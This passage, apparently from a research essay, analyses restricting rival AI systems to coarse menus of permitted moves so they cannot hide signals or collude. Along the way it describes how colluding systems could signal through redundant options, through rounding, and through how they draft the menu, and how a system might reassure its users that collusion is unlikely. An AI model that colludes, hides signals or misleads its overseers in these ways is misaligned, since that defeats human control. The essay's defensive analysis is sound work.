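Each bit of signalling capacity the designer removes quadruples the error. Going from one option to two adds one bit and removes 75 per cent of the original error, while going from eight to 16 also adds one bit but removes only another 1.2 per cent.

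Squared error is a reasonable measure of lost performance when the payoff changes smoothly, because the payoff curve is flat at its peak and the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best share. If the loss is instead proportional to the error, as when a side overpays, the average error is $1/(4k)$ and removing a bit only doubles it. The first few options are still the most valuable in that case, but later ones matter more than the table implies.

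In a negotiation, rounding can also lose a deal entirely, as in the used-car sale where no permitted price lay between 6,600 and 6,700. If permitted prices are 500 apart, a range of agreement 100 wide contains one only a fifth of the time. But the deals lost this way are the least valuable ones. The buyer and seller of that car would have gained only 100 between them, and any deal worth at least 500 would still have been possible, provided its price was within the menu's range.

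### Auctions and matching with very few options

Auction theory gives similar results for contests. *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) studies bidders who may each send only a few bits. In its simplest example, Alice and Bob want the same item, and each values it at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Alice bids "high" if her value is above 1/3, and Bob does if his is above 2/3. The higher bid wins, and Bob wins ties.

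The winner's value averages 0.648, compared with 0.667 if the item always went to the bidder who valued it more and 0.5 if a coin toss decided. One bit from each bidder therefore achieves eight-ninths of the possible gain over a coin toss. The best auction that treats both bidders alike averages 0.625, or three-quarters of the gain. Unequal thresholds do better because a tie then helps show who values the item more. If both bid "high", Bob probably values it more, since his threshold is higher. Giving two rival AI systems different permitted payments might therefore improve the result and also make it harder for them to coordinate on holding back.

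With $k$ permitted bids, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$, as in the rounding model. Blumrosen and his co-authors also show that extra rounds save little communication, which helps a designer who wants few rounds. Two bidders can do as well in one simultaneous round as in any series of rounds if their messages are twice as long.

These results assume a single item, independent values that each bidder knows, and a designer who knows how likely each value is. They also measure the item's value to whoever wins it, so a loss that is small in total can still be serious for a faction that loses a fishing zone through rounding.

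A coarse menu can also work well when the task is to match two lists. McAfee (2002), in *Coarse Matching*, started from California's rolling blackouts, which cut off most customers without regard to how much they needed electricity. Ideally, the customers who value power most would get the most reliable supply, but ranking everyone is cumbersome. McAfee asked how much of the benefit two classes, high and low priority, would capture. If values and reliability are both spread evenly from 0 to 1, random matching yields 1/4 on average, two equal classes yield 5/16, and perfect matching yields 1/3. Two classes therefore capture 75 per cent of the gain from perfect matching over random matching. If both follow bell curves instead, the share is about 63 per cent.

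McAfee proved that two classes always capture at least half the gain if both distributions meet certain conditions, which exclude very heavy tails. Without those conditions, the share can fall towards zero. If one fishing zone is worth a hundred times as much as the others, a menu with only the labels "above average" and "below average" will waste strong patrols on mediocre zones. *Generalized coarse matching* (Shao, 2016) covers more classes and a wider range of matching problems, and derives limits on the loss that shrink in inverse proportion to the square of the number of classes.

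The placement of the options also matters. In *Optimal Design of English Auctions with Discrete Bid Levels*, David, Rogers and colleagues (2007) worked out which price levels raise the most revenue in an ascending auction. With two bidders and evenly spread values, equal steps are best, but with more bidders the steps should shrink as the price rises. As a rule of thumb, the levels should be closest together around the prices where such auctions usually end. If most fishing bids settle between $4.4 million and $4.6 million, a menu of nine payments should include several in that range.

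### Poker players and robots

Game-playing programs have long used coarse menus to save computing time. No-limit poker allows up to 20,000 actions, or 14.3 bits per move. The program in *Student of Games* (2021) had only three, or at most 1.6 bits: fold, match the current bet, or raise by a single permitted amount. Other programs with short lists of bets have also remained strong in the full game. Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, had a longer list. According to *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021), Libratus could open the betting in the last round of a hand with six sizes of bet, from a quarter of the pot to eight times the pot, or bet everything.

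Short lists work because most of the 20,000 actions are near-duplicates. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) notes that a player with $20,000 probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 one. Choices between such similar bets would also make the best hidden signals, because they barely affect the player's results.

A well-chosen short list of moves can beat a longer one. The poker program in *RL-CFR* (2024) picked its permitted bets to suit each situation, and beat a version with a finer fixed list by 23 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker opponent. A gate could change its menu with the situation without adding any signalling, as long as the change depended only on facts both sides already knew. If a system could choose its own menu, that choice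 would also carry information.

Robots can manage with even fewer options. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trained simulated robots to walk, run and balance using only the strongest push in either direction at each joint. On most tasks, these robots did about as well as ones that could push with any force. Control theory explains this result. If effort isn't penalized and a push's effect is proportional to its force, the best push is nearly always the strongest one available, so the forces in between go unused.

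The restriction hurt performance when effort was penalized. A cart could swing up a pole and balance it, but it kept incurring penalties for hard pushes when gentle ones would have been enough. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) therefore started robots with coarse actions, which make it easier to explore, and added finer ones during training. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) gives a typical sequence as two, three, five and then nine options for each joint.

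These results are less encouraging for a gate than they look, because the robots can make up for coarse moves by making many of them. A robot with two options can imitate a gentle push by alternating quickly between hard pushes. One of the robots in the 2024 work had 38 joints, so even with two options per joint it could send up to 38 bits at every step, more than the 34.7 bits in one unrestricted fishing offer. If the gate also limits the number of moves, coarse options will reduce competence more.

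Splitting a precise choice into several coarse ones doesn't reduce the capacity for hidden signalling. The method in *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024) picks one of a few intervals, divides it again and repeats. Three successive choices among three intervals can reach 27 positions, but they carry 4.8 bits in total, the same as a single choice among 27.

### What do language-model agents lose?

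Long menus can confuse language models. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro operated a computer with software tools. When the researchers showed it all 158 tools instead of only the relevant ones, its accuracy on tasks where tools help fell from 24.9 to 18.0 per cent. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) found that success rose as the list grew to 20 tools, because the right tool was more likely to be on it, but was no higher with 30.

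More capable models benefit less from short lists of tools. In *InData* (2025), a small model's score on easy questions rose from 11.1 to 42.8 per cent when it was given only the tools it needed, but large models did better with all 100 tools. A designer who tests a menu on a small model may therefore underestimate how much it reduces a strong model's performance.

Restricting capable models to a single tool has mixed effects. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared agents that had a full set of tools with agents that could only type commands into a shell. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed:

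| Model | Bug fixing, all tools | Bug fixing, shell only | Terminal tasks, all tools | Terminal tasks, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model kept calling tools it no longer had, which ended 66 per cent of its shell-only runs on the terminal tasks. Part of its loss therefore came from unfamiliarity with the menu, which practice might reduce. Yang, Yu and Desell ran a similar test in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026). They limited Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to one tool that runs code, and success rates changed by less than three percentage points.

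However, a one-tool menu is not coarse if the tool accepts free text, since a 100-character command can carry more than 600 bits. Both coding studies show that agents can manage with few tools, but neither shows that they can manage with few bits.

Restrictions on the form of a model's answer are more relevant. A common method blocks every forbidden word or symbol as the model writes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a model would give the right answer 60 per cent of the time, a permitted wrong answer 20 per cent and a forbidden answer 20 per cent. Blocking the forbidden answers raises its accuracy to 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proved in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that such blocking never lowers accuracy if the right answer is still permitted and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. In their tests on eleven open models, most of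 the apparent harm came from differences in prompts and formats.

A rigid form can still hurt performance if the model has to reason inside it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with under 3 billion parameters may produce a valid form that contains a wrong answer. A gate can avoid this by letting each system reason freely in private and restricting only the final move. The reasoning doesn't need to be restricted because the rival never sees it.

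The closest test to a negotiation through a gate comes from Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Nine models bargained over the quantity and price of a supply contract, either with messages or with numbers alone:

| | With messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of the possible joint gain achieved, all models | 95.4% | 92.8% |
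| Same share, weakest models | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Same share, strongest models | 98.9% | 98.3% |

For the strongest models, deleting the messages barely reduced the total gain, but some models' shares of it changed. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. One faction might therefore object to a gate even if the two sides together lose very little. The models could still choose any numbers, so the experiment measured the effect of removing messages but not of rounding numbers.

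In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let one model pass another only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, in order to stop hidden commands. In their shopping agent, one model read each customer review and passed on two scores from 0 to 10, which is at most 6.9 bits per review. They report that such agents remained useful, including on tasks that would be impractical if nothing could pass. For example, an agent fixing a bug would have to guess where it was without a file and line number. But an unrestricted whole number can carry a long signal even though it can't carry a command, so limiting hidden signals would also require limiting the range of each number.

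### Moves with many parts

The rounding model becomes much less favourable when one move sets several quantities. Suppose a menu allows six bits per move and divides them equally among the parts:

| Parts in each move | Options for each part | Share of the rounding error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 25% |

Keeping eight options for every part takes three bits per part, so a move with ten parts would need 30 bits. The designer can save some bits by giving fewer options to the parts that matter less. A part whose errors do four times as much harm as another's should get one more bit, which doubles its number of options.

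The parts may also depend on each other, as when two neighbouring zones are worth more together than apart. Blumrosen and his co-authors contrast their single-item result with auctions for combinations of items, where even a roughly efficient allocation can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

When a seller limits a menu of bundles and prices, the revenue lost depends heavily on whether the buyer's values for the items are linked. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016), in *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation*, proved that if the values are independent, a finite menu can get as close as the seller likes to the highest possible revenue. *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013) gives an example with linked values in which revenue grows in direct proportion to the number of menu entries, until there are as many entries as goods. In that example,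 each entry removed from a menu of that size loses the same amount of revenue.

### Situations the menu leaves out

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues depends on the menu including the right answer. If the menu excludes it, even a highly capable system has no chance of choosing it. In the fishing dispute, a menu of bids and patrols may work perfectly for months, until a disabled trawler needs towing away from rocks and the menu has no entry for that. Average performance on ordinary days is a very poor guide to this kind of loss.

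Agents can also be bad at finding substitutes. In *Hell or High Water* (2025), language models had to complete tasks with a fixed set of functions, some of which failed. The best model tested, Gemini 2.0, became much less accurate when it had to find another way to complete the task. Newer models may well do better, but they will have no alternative to try if the menu allows only one way to do something and it fails.

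The largest losses come from poker programs that face moves outside their own menus. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested a program with four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. An opponent limited to the same four actions could win at most 0.09 big blinds per hand from it, but an opponent with 56 bet sizes won 2.403, more than three times what a player loses by folding every hand.

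The program lost so much because it treated each unfamiliar bet as the nearest one on its own list. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that a program whose list has only bets of 10,000 and 15,000 cannot correctly calculate the odds when it faces a bet of 12,000. A gate restricts only the moves a system may make, so a system that learns about the whole contest should lose less. But if the system may face opponents that don't keep to the menu, its designer should include such opponents in training.

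### When a small disadvantage decides the contest

A small average loss can still change who wins. Suppose two sides compete in 101 rounds and the side that wins more rounds gets the whole prize. If a coarse menu lowers one side's chance of winning each round from 50 to 45 per cent, its chance of winning the prize falls from 50 to about 16 per cent.

If only one side has to bid from a menu with $100,000 steps, its rival can outbid it by a dollar and force it to pay another $100,000 or give up. This need not happen if both sides have the same menu. If neither can bid between $4.3 million and $4.4 million, neither can win by offering $4.31 million. But each side still has a reason to abandon the menu if it can do so alone.

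Identical menus can still be unfair. A side with a few large ships may need only three patrol sizes, while one with many small boats could benefit from 20. The designer should therefore measure how much competence each side loses, and may have to give the sides different options to make the losses similar.

### The "other" option

An "other" option, with space for the system to describe the move it wants, would solve many of these problems, but the description would reopen the channel for hidden signals. A hundred offers from the 72-option menu can carry only about as much information as a short paragraph of English, so one such paragraph under "other" could double the channel's capacity over the whole contest.

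Listing rare moves in advance adds much less capacity for hidden signals. Adding 72 emergency moves, such as towing a trawler or evacuating a harbour, would increase capacity by only one bit per move, or 100 bits over 100 moves. If these moves are available only when people or a sensor unlock them, as with emergency exceptions to the timetable, they add almost no capacity the rest of the time.

Some situations will still be missing from the menu. For these, the system could use "other" to privately ask people on its own side to decide what to do and write the move themselves, so the rival would never see the system's description. This is slower, and a persuasive system could still influence what they write, but it would have to get its signal past people who are trying to solve a real problem. The designer can also search the gate's record of refused submissions for moves to add to the menu.

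### How long should the menu be?

A designer can choose the length by plotting performance against residual bits and stopping where another option adds more signalling than value. To compare the two, the designer has to put a price on each bit. Suppose a fixed move would cost a side $60,000 on average compared with the best move, so that rounding to $k$ options costs $60{,}000/k^2$. Suppose also that the designer would pay $1,000 to prevent one bit of signalling:

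| Options | Loss from rounding | Cost of the bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| 4 | $3,750 | $2,000 | $5,750 |
| 8 | $938 | $3,000 | $3,938 |
| 9 | $741 | $3,170 | $3,911 |
| 16 | $234 | $4,000 | $4,234 |

Nine options are best here. In general, if a fixed move loses $L$ and each bit costs $c$, setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

$$k=\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot\frac{L}{c}}\approx1.18\sqrt{\frac{L}{c}}$$

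The square root makes the best menu size less sensitive to the price of a bit, which nobody can know precisely. If the true price were $4,000, the best menu would still have five options.

Colluders may need a certain number of bits before they can do any harm, so assigning a fixed amount of harm to each bit describes some pacts poorly. The pact to divide fishing zones, for example, took about 84 bits over 26 weekly offers. Over 26 offers, a menu of nine options allows at most 82.4 bits, while a menu of ten allows up to 86.4. But the colluders might find a simpler pact, so a designer should not rely on such a narrow margin.

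For a real contest, the designer would have to measure the performance curve in simulation. One way is to start with a long menu, let the systems practise with it, and then repeatedly remove the option whose absence does the least harm. Near-duplicates will go first because they add almost no value, though they do add ways to signal. Detecting a fall in the win rate from 50 to 49 per cent takes about 20,000 simulated contests for each menu. The tests should also include emergencies that the people who wrote the menu did not know about at the time.

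The simulations should also record how much the two systems hold back from competing, since larger price steps can make holding back easier even without signalling. If removing an option makes them hold back more, the designer may do better to keep it, even though it increases the number of bits each move can carry.

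## Who could impose and maintain the menu between rivals?

An auctioneer such as the FCC can make bidders use its menu because it controls what they want to buy. Usually nobody has that kind of power over both rivals in a dispute. The rivals could appoint a neutral operator or agree that each will restrict its own AI system to the menu, or one side could act alone.

| Arrangement | Signalling it limits | Who bears the competence cost | How people could notice a breach |
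|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral operator passes on only listed moves | Both directions | Both sides | The operator refuses the move and logs it |
| Each side gates its own system by agreement | Both directions, if both comply | Both sides | The rival's people see a move that isn't on the menu |
| One side gates its own system's moves | From its system to the rival's | That side | Its own people compare the moves with the menu |
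| One side rounds what its system sees | From the rival's system to its own | That side | Its own people check what the system received |

A neutral operator offers the strongest protection, because neither side can secretly widen its menu. But the operator can restrict only the moves that pass through it. In the fishing dispute, a third country could relay bids for zones, but it couldn't control when a patrol boat left harbour. Both sides would also have to trust the operator's software, which shouldn't rely on an AI model related to either of theirs. People on both sides can check for tampering by comparing what one side submitted with what the other received.

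If each side gates its own system, neither can easily inspect the other's gate. The think-tank report *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) discusses a similar problem with autonomous weapons. States can't see the code in a rival's drone, but they can see how it behaves, so rules about behaviour are easier to check. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also lists limits on observable behaviour among the ways to verify an agreement, along with intrusive inspections and restrictions on computing infrastructure. A coarse menu is a limit on observable behaviour. If bids must be multiples of $100,000, a rival can see that a bid of $4,260,000 breaks the rule.

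People on the receiving side have to check each move against the menu themselves or use a simple lookup program. Their AI system might see an off-menu move first, but a colluding system would have no reason to report it.

A promise by side A that its gate picks harbours at random is harder to check, because side B sees only which harbour each boat left from. A's gate could seal random numbers in advance, combine them with numbers that B supplies afterwards, and open the seal once the patrols are over. B could then confirm the draws without having been able to predict them. Proving something about the AI system itself is much harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several open technical problems that countries would have to solve before they could show each other that their AI systems have certain properties.

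### What can one side do alone?

A side can restrict its own AI system without its rival's consent. It can coarsen the moves the system makes, or round the rival's moves before they reach the system.

In the pact to divide eight fishing zones, A's system had to send about 84 bits over 26 weekly offers. If A's side limits its system to an eight-option menu, the system can send at most 78 bits, so the pact fails in that form. But B's system, which is still unrestricted, can send about 900 bits in the same number of offers. It could decide who gets which zone and signal the division to A's system, which would only have to comply. The menu limits how much A's system can reveal, but doesn't stop it from following instructions.

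Rounding what A's system sees has the opposite effect. A's gate could sort each of B's offers into one of eight categories and show it to A's system only on the hour. B's system could then send at most 78 bits in 26 offers. A's system could still leak its own side's patrol plans, because it doesn't need a reply from B's system to do so.

A pact that needs many bits in both directions fails if either direction carries too few. A side that doesn't know what kind of pact to expect should limit both directions, and it can do this alone. This caps signalling as tightly as a joint agreement would, but that side bears the whole loss of competence. Even limiting both directions would hardly affect the pact to prolong the dispute, which may need a hint of only 0.19 bits.

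Some evidence suggests that restricting what one system sees can disrupt collusion. In a pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices were much closer to the competitive level when one seller had less access to the other's past prices, though the experiment withheld information instead of rounding it.

Rounding can also make it hard for a system to respond well. If B offers $4,260,000 for a zone and A's system receives the figure as $4.3 million, the system can't safely accept without the exact sum. The gate can collect the system's lowest acceptable price beforehand and compare it with the exact offer. The system then receives at most one more bit, which is whether the offer was high enough.

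The direction of rounding matters too. If the gate rounds to the nearest step, a rival that finds out can offer $4,250,000 and get credit for $4.3 million. If the gate always rounds down, a rival gains little by bidding between steps, so an honest rival has a reason to bid in whole steps.

### When is mutual restriction stable?

Each side can gain an edge by giving its system more options, but the system then has more room to betray it. Let $g$ be the edge a side gains when only its menu is wide, and $d$ the loss to the side with the narrow menu. Let $b_1$ be a side's expected loss from betrayal by its own system when only that side has widened its menu, and $b_2$ the expected loss to each side when both have. If both widen, their edges cancel. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

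| | B stays narrow | B widens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays narrow | $0,\ 0$ | $-d,\ g-b_1$ |
| A widens | $g-b_1,\ -d$ | $-b_2,\ -b_2$ |

Mutual restriction is stable if neither side gains by widening alone, which requires $b_1\ge g$. Mutual widening is stable if neither side gains by narrowing its menu alone, which requires $d\ge b_2$. Leaving aside exact ties, there are four cases:

| | $d<b_2$ | $d>b_2$ |
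|---|---|---|
| $b_1>g$ | Both stay narrow | Both stay narrow or both widen, depending on what each expects |
| $b_1<g$ | One widens and the other stays narrow | Both widen |

Suppose a damaging pact would cost each side $40 million. If the chance of one in any month is 10 per cent when one menu is wide and 15 per cent when both are, each side's expected monthly loss is $4 million in the first case and $6 million in the second. Suppose also that having the only wide menu is worth $2 million a month and costs the other side $8 million. Then neither side gains by changing its menu alone, whether both menus are restricted or both are wide. Both sides prefer restriction, but a side that expects its rival to widen its menu will widen its own too, because it would lose $6 million instead of at least $8 million.

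*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this structure a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between states to build superintelligence, in which each state might lose control of its own AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before each state would rather pause, provided its rival pauses too. In one case, racing is the only stable outcome even if both states accept that it will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. The equivalent here is both sides widening the menu.

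CNAS argues that the ideal rule is self-enforcing, meaning that breaking it is against a side's own interests. Whether a menu meets this standard depends partly on how far each side trusts its AI system. In the example, a side gains by widening its menu unilaterally if it puts the monthly chance of a pact between the systems below 5 per cent, but not if it puts the chance at 10 per cent. A colluding system therefore has a reason to reassure its users that a pact is unlikely and to exaggerate how much they lose by keeping to the menu. People should base both estimates on tests that the system doesn't run.

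Monitoring can keep both menus narrow even when widening would pay in the short run. Suppose the edge is worth $6 million a month, so a side that widens alone gains $2 million a month. Once its rival notices and widens too, each loses $6 million a month. In a 12-month dispute, widening in secret pays only if the rival takes more than nine months to notice, and a single off-menu bid would reveal it. The threat of retaliation is weakest near the end of the dispute, when the rival has little time left to respond.

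Monitoring may not be enough if one side can comply only at a severe disadvantage. CNAS gives the example of prize law, the old rules on how warships could attack and seize merchant ships. Submarines couldn't follow these rules without surfacing and risking attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. A menu that suits one side much better than the other could fail in the same way.

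### Who should write the menu?

If an untrusted AI system drafts the menu, it can include redundant options that serve as signals. Suppose a contest needs 72 distinct moves, but the draft has 288 entries, with four versions of each move that differ only in wording. The extra entries add two bits per move, or 200 bits over 100 moves, and a system can use them without hurting its performance.

Someone other than the system that drafted the menu has to find and merge duplicate options. People can first rewrite each option as a set of fixed fields, such as the zone, the number of boats and the hour, so that options with the same meaning become identical. They can then swap the remaining options for one another in many simulated situations, and merge two options if the swap never changes either side's result by more than a small preset amount. The drafting system must not supply the simulator.

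They should compare each option with the one they intend to keep, not just with its nearest neighbour. Otherwise a chain of small differences could lead them to merge a $4.1 million payment with a $4.9 million one. Options that are equal on most days but differ in a storm should stay on the menu, and the gate can choose between them on ordinary days.

The choice of options for a menu can carry information even when the menu contains no duplicates, because the rival's system can see which options are on it. If an AI system picks 72 options from 1,000 reasonable candidates, its selection can carry up to about 369 bits, more than half of what 100 offers from the finished menu could carry. People can remove most of this capacity by filling the menu by a simple rule, such as spacing payments evenly.

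Later changes to the menu need the same care, because a system can gradually shape the menu if designers add moves it has repeatedly tried to submit.

### Standard signals between hostile navies

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped each other, and both navies' ships and aircraft made threatening movements. The two countries responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, ships had to use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near each other, and each side had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. The navies exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review the agreement.

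*International Signaling*, a chapter of a US Navy manual, lists about 45 signals for American and Russian ships to use under the agreement. For example, "IR 1" means that a ship is engaged in oceanographic operations. Some signals include one of ten direction codes, or a distance in hundreds of metres or yards. Choosing one of these signals conveys about 5.5 bits, slightly less than choosing one of the 72 fishing offers.

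This list was meant to make communication clearer, not to limit it, although it resembles a coarse menu. The wider International Code of Signals even has a signal, YZ, meaning that the next words are in plain language. The agreement also left captains a wide choice of course, speed and timing, as long as they avoided dangerous manoeuvres.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. So rivals can keep to a shared set of signals during a long confrontation, but the agreement provides no evidence about collusion, which it was not meant to prevent.

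The agreement also shows how people handle breaches. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations between 11 and 18 April 1980, and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. But the US Navy warned in a message that its forces were underreporting incidents with Russia, which weakened its position at the annual talks. A gate would avoid this problem by logging every move automatically.

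### Fixed formats for nuclear notices

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work somewhat like a pair of checkpoints for messages between rivals. According to the US State Department, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up one in each capital, with a direct link between them, and both opened in April 1988. According to the department's *NRRC Watch Center*, US government agencies draft notices in agreed formats, watch officers check each notice against its format and the treaty, and the American centre sends it within a set time window.

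The US Department of Defense publishes 42 message formats for New START, a treaty on American and Russian nuclear arms. They have fixed fields and a standard date style, and notices of bomber visits abroad have a list of ten regions. But they would leave large gaps if used as a coarse menu. Every format has a free-text field for remarks, one format accepts any additional message about the treaty, and the sender of a bomber notice can give exact coordinates instead of a region. These gaps suit the purpose of the centres that exchange these messages, which is to help each side understand the other. The formats also report moves without restricting them.

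The record gives some support for using separate national gates rather than a joint one. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) describes the 1988 agreement to announce ballistic missile launches as a model of how technical cooperation can survive extreme political tension. However, attempts to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center failed because of disputes over missile defence and trust.

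### Do current proposals for military AI include a menu?

Recent proposals mostly concern which decisions people must make and which actions AI systems must never take. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

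Human approval can't replace a menu. A commander who approves a patrol from the eastern harbour can judge whether it is sensible, but not whether the system chose east over west to send a signal.

Other proposals would ban specific actions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson argues that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines around nuclear weapons, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. One hypothetical first step in *An International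 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a US–Chinese pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Such bans could prevent very dangerous moves, but they would barely limit signalling. Banning half of the offers a system could make in the fishing dispute would remove only one of the 34.7 bits in an unrestricted offer. To reduce signalling capacity substantially, an agreement has to list the moves it permits instead of the ones it forbids.

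The two governments also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification, and sees it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests it may be too early for AI arms control and also points to confidence-building measures.

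If rivals adopted a menu, people could use a similar channel to ask whether an off-menu move was a mistake. They might not get a quick answer. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. While waiting for a reply, the receiving side can use its own gate to keep the off-menu move from reaching its AI system.
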